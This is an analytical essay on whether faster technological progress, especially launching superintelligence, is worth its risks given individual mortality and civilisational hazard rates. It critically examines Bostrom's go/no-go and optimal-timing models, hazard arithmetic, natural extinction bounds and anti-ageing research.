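# Whether faster technological progress is worth its dangers when people and civilisations are already at risk

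## The question and the terms it needs

The case for accepting dangerous technological progress starts from the fact that people and civilisations are already in danger. A society that rejects a hazardous new technology goes on facing every danger the technology might have removed. Some philosophers and economists therefore think that the usual comparison, between a technology's benefits and the new hazards it brings, is incomplete. Their argument has two versions, one about individual people and one about civilisation as a whole.

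The individual version of the question concerns a person who will die anyway but could try a risky cure. Everyone now alive will die, most within a few decades, so a technology that might end ageing could be worth the risk even if it might also kill its users. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this case for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and likens its development to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

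For civilisation, the question is whether a world that already has nuclear weapons and the beginnings of engineered disease should develop technology faster. If later technology would make such a world safe, faster development shortens the time it spends at risk. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) conclude from an economic model that concern for long-term survival should typically favour faster development. Their conclusion relies on the "time of perils" hypothesis, that the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period.

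In both versions, the choice is between living with a small danger that keeps adding up and accepting a larger one that might remove it. Whether the larger danger is worth accepting depends on how large each danger is and how each changes over time.

### Adding up a danger over time

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a death or catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Very few people die at 105, for example, but only because very few live that long. Those who do have a very high hazard rate.

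Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over time. If the rate is constant, this is the rate multiplied by the number of years. A cumulative risk of H gives a survival probability of e^(−H), where e is about 2.718. For example, a hazard rate of 1 per cent a year for 40 years gives a cumulative risk of 0.4, and e^(−0.4) is about 0.67, so the chance of surviving the 40 years is about 67 per cent. Multiplying 0.99 by itself forty times gives about the same result. This is higher than the 60 per cent found by subtracting 40 from 100, because each year's 1 per cent applies only to those who have survived the earlier years. Cumulative risk can also exceed 1. A value of 1 leaves a 37 per cent chance of survival, and a value of 2 leaves about 14 per cent.

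Hazard rates rarely stay constant. If δ(s) stands for the rate at time s, the probability of surviving to time t is

S(t) = e^(−∫₀ᵗ δ(s) ds)

where the integral is the area under the curve of the hazard rate. This form brings out something that matters a good deal for civilisations. A constant rate of 0.1 per cent a year looks mild, but over 10,000 years it adds up to 10, and the chance of surviving that is about 1 in 22,000. If the rate starts at 0.1 per cent and halves every century, the total never passes 0.2, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 82 per cent.

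Dangers also differ in how speed affects them. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces this distinction to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition. Bostrom's example is a soldier with his head above the parapet, who is more likely to be hit by a sniper the longer he keeps it there. Step risk, or transition risk, comes from moving to a new technology, however long the move takes. Bostrom compares it to crossing a minefield, where doubling the speed does not halve the danger.

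*Survivorship curves and existential risk* (Sandberg, 2017) plots survival against time, showing state risk as a steady downward slope and step risk as a sudden drop. If a step carries a one-off probability p of disaster, and the state risk before and after it adds up to H, the chance of surviving both is (1 − p) × e^(−H). Acceleration here means passing through the same sequence of technologies in less time. It reduces H but leaves p unchanged, unless haste makes the step itself more dangerous. Sandberg concludes that a risky step that lowers state risk should come early, provided that taking it early does not make it more dangerous, while a step that leaves state risk unchanged can be postponed indefinitely.

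Human inventions can create state risk as well as step risk. A nuclear arsenal is human-made, and the danger from it grows with every year it exists. EA Forum roughly matches state risk with nature and step risk with human invention, and its inference that most existential risk comes from moving to new conditions, since most of it is human-made, seems too quick.

### What would be lost, and by whom

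An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gives death, severe brain damage and a life sentence as examples of "terminal" outcomes for one person, because a person can go on living and still lose nearly everything they hoped to do. A civilisation could be in a similar position under, say, a tyranny that nobody can ever remove.

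Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually whatever it does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe is dying out early.

How broadly we define existential catastrophe can tilt the argument. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, lists four classes, including permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never comes close to the greatest technological power that is feasible. Accepting that list partly settles the question in advance, because a world that gave up dangerous technology for good and then lived contentedly for a million years would count as a catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a narrower test, a loss of human welfare as complete and permanent as extinction. Under that test, the contented world is not a catastrophe. The narrower test is fairer for asking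 whether speed helps humanity survive.

The answer also depends on whose interests count. On the person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist, or who will exist whatever is chosen, matter. On the impersonal view, possible future people count too, including those whose existence depends on the choice. Suppose a couple with two children are thinking about having a third. On both views, the parents' lost sleep matters, as does the attention the first two children would lose. The happy life the third child might have is a reason to go ahead only on the impersonal view.

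The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* gives a looser form of the person-affecting intuition, on which an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for some existing or future person. The difference matters here because any large change in the pace of technology would alter who meets whom and when they have children. After a few generations, hardly any of the people alive would have existed without the change. In practice, the stricter view therefore covers only people alive now and a few who will be born very soon. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes existing people as the group whose interests matter. For them, the main danger is their own death. On the impersonal view, existential catastrophe matters far more, since it would also prevent the existence of everyone who might have come later.

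### How large the background dangers are

Bostrom puts deaths worldwide at about 170,000 a day, or some 62 million a year. Background mortality is the yearly chance that a person dies of ordinary causes if the technology in question never arrives. To estimate it, Bostrom takes global life expectancy at birth, roughly 73 years, subtracts the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, and rounds the difference to 40 years of remaining life. If the risk of death stays constant, average remaining life is 1 divided by the yearly rate, so 40 years corresponds to 2.5 per cent a year.

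The 62 million deaths a year amount to about 0.75 per cent of a world population of a little over 8 billion, less than a third of the 2.5 per cent figure. The two differ because the human hazard rate climbs steeply with age and the world's population is still fairly young, so most of its deaths lie ahead. The 2.5 per cent figure spreads the risk of death evenly over a person's remaining years, which simplifies the arithmetic but is wrong for almost any particular person. For healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, Bostrom gives a mortality rate of only 0.05 to 0.08 per cent a year.

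Writers often put the risk to civilisation at 0.1 per cent a year. The figure comes from the Stern Review, the report on the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern led for the British government in 2006. Stern needed a rate for discounting benefits in the distant future, and used the chance that nobody would be around to enjoy them. He assumed the figure rather than measuring it. Over a century it amounts to about a 9.5 per cent chance, close to the 10 to 20 per cent that Bostrom called fairly typical among people who had studied the matter. Bostrom warned that such estimates rest heavily on subjective judgement.

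The estimates agree, but they cover a whole century and so include dangers from technologies that do not exist yet. A civilisation that stopped inventing things today would not face those dangers, so its hazard rate could be well below 0.1 per cent. Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of existential hazard and found no single best method for producing them. It is probably safest to treat 0.1 per cent as a round figure for calculation.

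The natural part of the danger is much better understood, thanks to *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019). The paper works out which natural extinction rates are compatible with humanity still being here. It does this instead of adding up the chances of asteroids, supervolcanoes and other hazards, because any such list could miss something. If the natural extinction rate is μ a year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt), so a high μ makes a long record of survival very unlikely.

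*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. Surviving that long would be about a million times less likely at a natural extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 a year than at a rate near zero, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues regard any higher rate as practically ruled out. If a factor of ten is enough to reject a rate, the limit falls to 1 in 87,000. The genus *Homo* goes back about 2 million years, and applying the same factor of ten to that record puts the rate below 1 in 870,000 a year. People usually quote this last bound, but it is "likely" rather than nearly certain, and it assumes that the survival of earlier human species is evidence about our own.

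Survivorship bias could make these bounds too tight. Only a species that has lasted long enough to do science can study its own record, so humans may just have been lucky. The three authors tested this with several models of how long a species takes to become capable of science. In the simplest model, where that ability arises by chance at a constant rate, the bias loosens the bounds by at most about a factor of two. This is because, if extinction were very likely each year, the few species that survived to do science would mostly be those that developed it quickly, and they would look back on a short history. The bounds fail only if science takes a nearly fixed amount of time to develop, close to the full 200,000 years, which the authors find implausible.

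None of this covers dangers our ancestors did not face. Applying the same calculation, with the factor of ten, to the roughly 80 years since the first nuclear weapons rules out only hazard rates above about 2.8 per cent a year.

The table compares the three rates. Its last column shows how long each rate, if it stayed constant, would take to produce the same danger as a single step with a 10 per cent chance of disaster.

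| Danger | Hazard rate per year | Chance within 40 years | Time to match a 10 per cent step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's death from ordinary causes (Bostrom's average) | 2.5% | 63% | about 4 years |
| End of civilisation (Stern Review's assumption) | 0.1% | 4% | about 105 years |
| Human extinction from natural causes (upper bound from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues) | below 0.00012% | below 0.005% | more than 90,000 years |

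On these figures, the personal hazard is 25 times the civilisational one and more than 20,000 times the natural one, so the two versions of the argument can easily lead to different conclusions about the same technology. Suppose a step has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and otherwise removes the danger in question. For an average person who cares only about staying alive, taking the step now is as risky as waiting a little over four years. Someone who cares only whether civilisation survives could wait a century before facing the same risk, and waiting would be the better choice if the step became even slightly safer in that time.

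According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought that the state risk of the world before advanced AI was low compared with the step risk of AI itself, but that the person-affecting perspective favours faster progress.

The factor of 25 is an average, though. A healthy 22-year-old in a rich country faces a yearly chance of death slightly below the Stern Review's figure for the whole of civilisation. That person loses little by waiting a few years, but the loss grows with age.

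### Dangers that are hard to avoid

Background dangers are a reason to accept a risky technology only if people can't remove them by a safer route. So "hard to avoid" has to mean that the danger persists even if technology stands still and people behave sensibly.

Ageing fits that description best. A person can lower their hazard rate somewhat by quitting smoking or driving more carefully, but with present medicine it always rises again.

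The largest natural disasters fit it too. Some potential catastrophes are too big for humans to avoid or defend against at present, according to the review *Extinction of the human species* (2025). But the bound on natural extinction makes this a weak reason for hurrying. At 1 in 870,000 a year, natural hazards would take around 870 years to match the risk of a single step with a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction. The danger from asteroids can therefore justify only a very small risk from technology.

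Some dangerous technologies already exist, and nobody can uninvent them. Much of the earlier economic work compared risky growth with a perfectly safe standstill. In the 2025 version of their paper *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner object that this comparison fails as soon as any risky technology exists. Going backwards would not help much either. In the 2024 version, they imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might well be lower at first, but people would then largely have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again, and with enough repetitions, one would presumably end in catastrophe.

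Still, people can make a technology safer even if nobody can uninvent it. Governments can dismantle warheads, improve their early-warning systems and tighten the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, all without a new invention. It is uncertain how much of the danger such measures could remove, but the part they could remove is not a reason to take a risky step. A person facing old age has no comparable set of measures, so this premise is much stronger for individuals than for civilisation.

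## When a risky cure is worth taking

For individual people, the argument has four premises:

1. Without the new technology, everyone alive today will die within decades.
2. The technology could make their lives far longer.
3. No safer way of lengthening life would arrive in time for them.
4. A gamble that raises people's expected remaining years of life is worth taking.

If all four premises hold, people alive today should accept a dangerous technology whenever it raises their life expectancy. Hardly anyone disputes the first, but the other three are open to doubt.

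Technology optimists often put the argument more bluntly. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder" (Fortune, 2023). He counts only the lives AI might save. Another Fortune article (2023), published a day after that report, brought up the lives AI might end and questioned whether anyone seriously wanted to slow its use in medicine. The second point is weaker than it looks, because a general pause on AI would probably slow medical uses too.

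In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) weighs the deaths AI might cause against those from delaying it, and estimates that a decade's delay would cause nearly a billion deaths. That looks high, since about 620 million people would die in a decade at the present rate of 62 million a year, and medicine could not prevent all of those deaths. Barnett would still accept a year's delay if it cut the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, but thinks that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would hardly reduce the risk.

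### The go/no-go model

Bostrom asks how large the risk could be before the gamble stopped paying. His simplest model has only two options, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. If nobody launches it, the average person has 40 years left. If somebody does, there is a probability x that everyone dies at once. Otherwise, everyone's life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if

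(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

The 1,400-year figure is based on the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is about 0.07 per cent a year. If medicine could hold everyone at that rate permanently, average remaining life would be 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. People would still die, mostly from accidents and violence. Bostrom calls the figure conservative, since superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths too. But the model assumes that every survivor gets the treatment immediately, which is optimistic.

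The general version also allows for changes in the quality of life. Let m0 be background mortality and m1 the yearly death rate after a successful launch, and let q0 and q1 be the value of a year of life before and after. At a constant death rate m, a person can expect 1/m more years, so life without superintelligence is worth q0/m0 and the gamble is worth (1 − x) × q1/m1. The gamble is worth more if

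x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0)

The threshold depends only on the ratios of life expectancy and quality of life with and without superintelligence. Suppose ageing proves intractable and superintelligence adds just 20 years, raising life expectancy from 40 to 60. The threshold is then 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. Quality of life matters much more in this case than in the main one. If life after the launch were twice as good, the threshold would rise from 33 to 67 per cent here, but only from 97 to just under 99 per cent in the main case.

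The table gives Bostrom's two cases and then four variations on the main one. In the last two rows, people go on dying at 2.5 per cent a year until the treatments reach them.

| Case | Expected years without a launch | Expected years if the launch succeeds | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
| Success adds only 20 years | 40 | 60 | 33% |
| Success has a 10% chance of bringing 1,400 years, and otherwise adds nothing | 40 | 176 | 77% |
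| Success has a 1% chance of bringing 1,400 years, and otherwise adds nothing | 40 | 54 | 25% |
| Treatments arrive 20 years after the launch | 40 | 865 | 95% |
| Ordinary research brings the same treatments in 20 years anyway | 865 | 1,400 | 38% |

These results depend mostly on the figure of 1,400 years. If expected years of life are all that matters, even a 1 per cent chance of living that long would justify a one-in-four risk of killing everyone.

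### Russian roulette or surgery

Some critics compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that someone who refuses to play Russian roulette avoids the danger, whereas people are already in danger without superintelligence. He instead compares the choice to that of a patient with advanced coronary artery disease who is considering a bypass operation. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up over time. The operation concentrates the danger into a single day, and if it succeeds, the patient gains years of better health. The right choice depends on things like the patient's tolerance for risk and the chance that a more skilful surgeon will become available.

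Refusing a risky cure does have a downside, but the comparison with a heart patient makes it look more urgent than it is for most people. The heart patient has months to live, while the average person has about 40 years. We would expect a healthy 22-year-old to refuse an operation with a 50 per cent death rate and come back in a few decades, even if the operation might cure ageing.

Surgeons also know roughly how dangerous a bypass is because they have performed it on many patients. Nobody has launched a superintelligence, so any value of x is a guess, and nobody could learn from a first attempt that killed everyone.

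The biggest difference from surgery is that everyone would face the risk at once. When a patient dies in surgery, their children and friends live on. This doesn't affect the value of the gamble in the go/no-go model, because each person's expected years are the same whether they die alone or with everyone else. Most people would surely think it matters a great deal. A mother might accept a 30 per cent risk to her own life for a chance at a cure, but refuse to expose her children to the same risk. Patients also decide for themselves whether to have surgery, and the mathematician Haggstrom complains in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent in his paper.

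### How quickly superintelligence could lengthen lives

In the go/no-go model, death rates fall as soon as the launch succeeds, but medicine has never worked that fast. Bostrom himself doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would reduce mortality quickly, because new treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then take more time to reach people around the world. A superintelligence would face the same delays unless it found a way round them.

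The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes rough figures for each stage of testing, which AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* collects:

- Phase 1 tests safety and dose over several months, and about 70 per cent of drugs move on.
- Phase 2 looks for signs that a drug works and takes up to two years, and about 33 per cent move on.
- Phase 3 compares the drug with the alternatives in hundreds or thousands of patients over one to four years, and 25 to 30 per cent move on.

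At these rates, only about 6 or 7 in every 100 drugs get through all three phases. A superintelligence that could predict which drugs would fail might save a lot of time. But it could not as easily shorten the time a patient's body takes to respond to a drug or develop a late side effect.

AI has already sped up the laboratory work. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the biological target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. According to DonanımHaber's *Tamamen yapay zeka ile tasarlanan bir ilaç*, a Turkish news report, early discovery took 18 months, while getting a drug ready for human tests usually takes four to five years. In a 71-patient trial published in 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in those on a placebo.

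The trials have not sped up as much. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes a final-stage trial in which 320 patients will each take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. The first patient received a dose in September 2026. In the announcement, the lead investigator expects three to four years from the start of this trial to approval, if all goes well. That is at least twice as long as early discovery took. According to AIAIAI.FYI, as of October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, and its next decision on one was due in early 2027.

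Institutions can move faster when they want to. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome. But the vaccine trials could produce results in months because infections were so common. A trial of an anti-ageing treatment would need years to show that it reduced deaths.

Somebody then has to make the treatments and deliver them to billions of people. Barnett points out that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have led to widespread MRI scanners, because the scanners also needed other industries, such as large-scale plants for liquefying helium. For the same reason, Barnett expects that better medical AI alone would not reverse ageing, and thinks general-purpose AI that can do many kinds of human work would do far more for people's health.

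Still, slow delivery only slightly weakens the argument for the average person. In the table, a 20-year lag lowers the threshold only from 97 to 95 per cent, because most people would still be alive when the treatments came. The delay matters more to the old. The surgery comparison works best for someone with five years left to live, but that person would almost certainly die before the treatments arrived.

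A bigger uncertainty is whether superintelligence could stop ageing. For people to live 1,400 years, medicine would have to keep their death rate at that of a 22-year-old for centuries. Curing cancer or heart disease would not be enough, since people who escaped one disease of old age would soon die of another. No known law of nature rules out stopping ageing, but no human has come close to living that long, and the 97 per cent figure is based on the assumption that superintelligence would make it possible.

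### Whether ageing research could get there first

The third premise fails if medicine could extend lives without superintelligence. The most ambitious research tries to make old cells young again. In 2006 the biologist Shinya Yamanaka and his colleagues found four proteins that can return an adult cell to an embryo-like state. Partial reprogramming uses some or all of them for a limited time, to make the cell younger in some respects without losing its specialised function. The News International's *Can aging be reversed?* reports that in 2016 the method lengthened the lives of mice with progeria, a disease that resembles very fast ageing.

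In 2026 researchers tried it in people for the first time. In April, a doctor in California injected the treatment into the left eye of a man in his early seventies with advanced glaucoma, which damages the nerve between the eye and the brain (National Geographic, *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?*, 2026). A virus carries three reprogramming genes into cells at the back of the eye (Ledford, *World-first*, 2026). The genes are active only while the patient takes an antibiotic. This is a precaution, because reprogramming could make some cells cancerous. Life Biosciences, the company behind the trial, plans to treat about 18 people and follow them for five years.

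The first results came in October. Park (2026), in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*, reports that the treatment appeared safe in three patients and that two of them showed early signs of better sight. In Newsbeast's *Εμμονή με την αιώνια νεότητα για τους δισεκατομμυριούχους της Σίλικον Βάλεϊ*, a glaucoma specialist outside the trial called the data very early. He thought the treatment might have strengthened existing nerve signals in patients who still had some sight, without fully regenerating the tissue. An independent safety committee has approved triple the dose for the next group.

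This is a long way from treating a whole body. The company's chief scientific officer told Ledford that it hoped to do that someday but was working on one disease at a time. HuffPost's *Αντιγήρανση*, a Greek survey of the field, concludes that no treatment has yet been proven to reverse human ageing.

Another sign of progress comes from ageing clocks, which estimate how old a body is from measurements such as blood protein levels. Six clocks gave younger readings in patients who took Rentosertib. But Garth (2026), in *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test*, points out that slower ageing is hard to distinguish from successful treatment of the lung disease. A patient's blood may well look younger just because their lungs have improved. A younger reading is also not yet evidence that a patient will live longer.

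So on present evidence, nobody can count on ageing research to succeed in time. But the average person has 40 years to wait, which is a long time in medicine, and even a chance that the third premise is false weakens the argument. Suppose ordinary research has an even chance of producing the same treatments 40 years from now. Expected remaining life without superintelligence then rises from 40 years to about 290, and the threshold falls from 97 to 79 per cent. If ordinary research were certain to succeed in 20 years, the threshold would be 38 per cent, because a launch would bring the treatments forward by only 20 years.

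Even 38 per cent is too high, because it is calculated as if everyone died at a constant rate of 2.5 per cent a year. At that rate, 39 per cent of people alive today would die during a 20-year wait. At the actual rate of about 62 million deaths a year, the share would be closer to 15 per cent, or somewhat more as the population ages, and the highest risk worth taking would fall to around the same level. Bostrom accepts that AI short of superintelligence might produce effective anti-ageing treatments, and that this would be a reason to launch superintelligence later.

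### Killing 97 per cent so that the rest can live

The fourth premise counts a gamble as good if it raises expected years of life, but hardly anyone follows that rule. Bostrom imagines a coin flip in which heads doubles your remaining lifespan and tails kills you immediately. He thinks few people would accept it, even if heads also added an extra year. With that extra year, someone who has 40 years left would get an average of 40.5 years from the flip. One reason to refuse is that later years may be worth less to us than the next few, and Bostrom's more complicated models allow for this.

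People also care about more than how long they live. Haggstrom suspects that, if asked, the average person would accept less than a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess, not a survey result, but it seems more plausible than 97 per cent. A defender of the model could reply that such people are confused about what is good for them. Haggstrom calls this paternalism, and is especially unwilling to accept it when it involves a very high chance that everyone dies.

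A sharper objection came up in the online discussion of the paper. Bostrom notes that x can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Suppose someone could give 3 per cent of people 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97 per cent. The average would be 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, which is more than the 40 expected from doing nothing. Under the model, this is better than doing nothing and exactly as good as taking a 97 per cent risk of killing everyone, yet most people would call it an atrocity.

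The objection is also that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is worse than the mass killing. The killing leaves 3 per cent of humanity alive to have children, while the gamble has a 97 per cent chance of leaving nobody. The same reasoning applies at much lower risks, since a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone has the same expected death toll as killing 30 per cent of people for certain.

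Bostrom replied that the model shows only that, on its assumptions, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk up to 97 per cent. It was never meant to show that such a risk is acceptable, and it leaves out important considerations, including how the gains and losses fall on different people. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technological progress continue, even if the numbers are the same. The killing would also have an extremely unequal outcome even if everyone faced the same chance of being killed, and many people would count that against it.

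The last two points don't help much. A company that launches a system it believes has a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone is doing more than letting progress continue. Extinction would affect everyone equally, but few people who care about equality would think it any less bad for that. Bostrom's first point is much stronger, but in making it he gives up the fourth premise as stated, because he concedes that a gamble can raise life expectancy and still not be worth taking.

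## How long to wait while safety improves

Most patients would ask about having the operation later, when surgeons have got better at it, but the go/no-go model leaves out that option. If research makes superintelligence safer over time, people can choose when to launch it as well as whether to. Bostrom models this choice by assuming that the risk of a launch falls every year while people keep dying of ordinary causes.

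### The best date to launch

The model keeps background mortality, m0, at 1/40 a year and the death rate after a successful launch, m1, at 1/1,400. It adds three quantities:

- t is the number of years until the launch.
- p0 is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which safety research shrinks that probability, so that after t years it is p0 × e^(−rt).

If research removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, then r = −ln(1 − g). A yearly reduction of 10 per cent gives an r of about 0.105.

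A person's expected remaining years are the years before the launch plus the years after it:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 t))/m0 + e^(−m0 t) × (1 − p0 e^(−rt)) × 1/m1

The first term is the time a person can expect to live before the launch, which is a little less than t because some people die while they wait. In the second term, e^(−m0 t) is the chance of living to see the launch, the bracket is the chance that the launch goes well, and 1/m1 is the 1,400 years a person can expect to live after a successful launch.

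Waiting is worthwhile for as long as E(t) is rising. To find the peak, we differentiate E(t), set the result to zero and divide out the common factors, which leaves

p0 e^(−rt) × (m0 + r) = m0 − m1

Since p0 e^(−rt) is the risk on the day of the launch, the best day is the one on which the risk has fallen to

p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

Solving for the time gives

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

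If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the risk is already low enough and the best date is today.

The starting risk p0 does not appear in the formula for p*, so it affects how long people should wait but not the risk they should accept at launch. Suppose one person thinks a launch today would carry a 50 per cent risk and another thinks 95 per cent. If they agree about r, they should both want to launch at the same level of risk, but the second should want to wait about six years longer.

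With risk falling by 10 per cent a year, p* is about 18.6 per cent, and a starting risk of 50 per cent means waiting about 9.4 years. At the start, another year of research lowers the risk by about 5 percentage points. During that year 2.5 per cent of people die, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so waiting adds only about 1.25 points to the share of people who die. Once the risk is down to 18.6 per cent, the reduction in risk from another year and the deaths added by waiting are both about 2 points, so there is nothing more to gain.

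In this example, launching at once gives an average of 700 more years of life, and waiting 9.4 years gives about 910. The launch doesn't have to match the formula's date exactly, because waiting either 5 or 15 years still gives about 875. Waiting 30 years gives about 670, less than launching at once.

One reader of Bostrom's paper reran its model to see how much safety people could gain by giving up some of their own expected years of life. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, a wait of 8 months maximises life expectancy, at about 1,120 years. Someone willing to give up a tenth of those years would wait 11 years, by which time the risk would have fallen to about 6 per cent. Even a modest concern for anything besides one's own lifespan can therefore justify a much longer wait.

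### What the waiting time depends on

If safety never improves, r is zero and p* is 97 per cent, the same as in the go/no-go model. If risk falls by 10 per cent a year, p* is 18.6 per cent. So even on the go/no-go model's own terms, the very high risks it accepts are acceptable only if waiting would not make the launch any safer.

The assumption that a successful launch gives people 1,400 years also matters much less here. If it gave them only 200 years, p* would be about 15 per cent, compared with about 19 per cent if it gave them a million. Someone who waits can still gain those years later, so a larger gain is a reason to improve the odds of success as well as to hurry.

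The rate at which people die in the meantime matters much more. If background mortality were a tenth of Bostrom's figure, with everything else the same, p* would fall from 18.6 to about 1.7 per cent, and the wait from a starting risk of 50 per cent would rise from 9.4 to about 32 years. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder models the same trade-off with extinction risk in place of mortality and concludes that people who care only about their own survival should take bigger gambles than humanity should.

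Bostrom's 2.5 per cent figure is a problem because the decision to wait another year depends on the share of people who will die in that year, which is actually about 0.75 per cent. With that rate in the formula, p* is about 6 per cent and the wait is about 20 years. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, so their best date would be somewhat earlier. Still, using Bostrom's figure seems to cut the wait by nearly half.

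### Very slow and very fast progress

In the model, the slower safety improves, the longer people should wait, but only up to a point. The table shows the best wait for several rates of improvement.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31 years |
| 5% | 32% | none | 8.8 years | 21 years |
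| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table gives 14.3 years for the top right entry, which is a misprint.)

Suppose the starting risk is 50 per cent. If research removes 1 per cent of the remaining risk each year, waiting a year makes the launch only half a percentage point safer, which is less than the 1.25 points lost by waiting. If research removes 90 per cent a year, the risk falls to about 1 per cent in under two years, and waiting longer would reduce it very little. The optimal wait is longest, at about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by about 8 per cent a year. If it falls by less than about 2.3 per cent a year, the best choice is to launch immediately.

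Slow progress is a reason to launch now only if it will stay slow. Suppose risk falls by 1 per cent a year for five years and then, after a breakthrough, by 10 per cent a year. Someone who looked only at the present rate would launch at once and get an average of 700 more years, while someone who foresaw the breakthrough would wait about 14 years and get about 817. A government could also respond to slow progress by spending more on safety research, which the model does not allow for.

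### How people value later years

The calculations so far have given a year of life in the year 3000 the same weight as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, so Bostrom includes a discount rate, ρ, which makes each later year count for less. At 3 per cent a year, 1,400 expected years of life are worth about 33 undiscounted years, while the 40 expected years of an ordinary life are worth about 18. Success is then worth less than twice as much as ordinary life, instead of 35 times as much.

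The discount rate simply joins the other two rates at the bottom of the formula:

p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + ρ + r)

In the main example, the wait rises only from 9.4 to 11.3 years. The effect is much bigger when safety improves slowly. If risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, a 3 per cent discount rate turns an immediate launch into a wait of 29 years. Bostrom's tables include a wait of 612 years, for a starting risk of 80 per cent that falls by 0.1 per cent a year. Everyone now alive would be dead by then, so for them this amounts to never launching.

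A better quality of life after the launch is a reason to launch sooner. If life would be twice as good, the wait falls from 11.3 years to 6.7. But as the quality of life after the launch rises, p* only approaches (m0 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ + r), which is about 34 per cent here. People facing a 50 per cent risk should therefore still wait about 3.6 years for better odds, even if life after a successful launch were infinitely good.

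A higher discount rate can also shorten the wait if life is better after the launch. If life becomes twice as good, raising the rate from 3 to 5 per cent shortens the wait from 6.7 to 5.7 years, because impatient people dislike putting off the better life.

Bostrom also allows for people who would refuse to bet their lives on a coin flip. He uses a standard utility function in which the value of a life is proportional to x^(1 − γ), where x is its length in discounted, quality-adjusted years and a higher γ means more caution. He sets γ at 0.26, based on studies in health economics, so doubling x makes a life only about 1.67 times as valuable. The wait then rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years, and the risk at launch is about 21 per cent.

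This is a fairly mild form of caution. Someone with these preferences would accept a 40 per cent chance of dying immediately for a 60 per cent chance of doubling x. I doubt many people would take that bet, and anyone more cautious would want to wait longer.

### Pausing once the system exists

In the models so far, people could launch superintelligence today. In Bostrom's multiphase model, they first have to build it, and then they can choose to pause before using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of that pause. Until then, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once the superintelligence exists, they can run it under restrictions, look for ways it fails and use it to help with the research. Later the easy problems run out and progress slows.

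The table shows one version of the model, in which the system already exists and the risk starts at 50 per cent.

| Stage of the pause | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast progress | 3.6 months | 70% | 35% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| Moderate progress | 5 years | 5% | 20% |
| Very slow progress | indefinite | 2% | falls slowly |

The first 1.3 years of waiting nearly halve the risk, while the next five remove less than a quarter of what is left. A short pause at this point therefore reduces risk far more per year than a longer one. With the same discounting, quality of life and caution as before, the best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5 per cent, 1.3 years if it starts at 20 or 50 per cent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 per cent or more.

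Each of these pauses ends exactly when one stage changes to the next, because progress in the model suddenly slows at those points. Bostrom chose the points as illustrations. If the very fast stage lasted two years, the best pause would often be longer. The model gives a good reason to pause just after the system exists, but we can't use it to determine whether that pause should last months or years.

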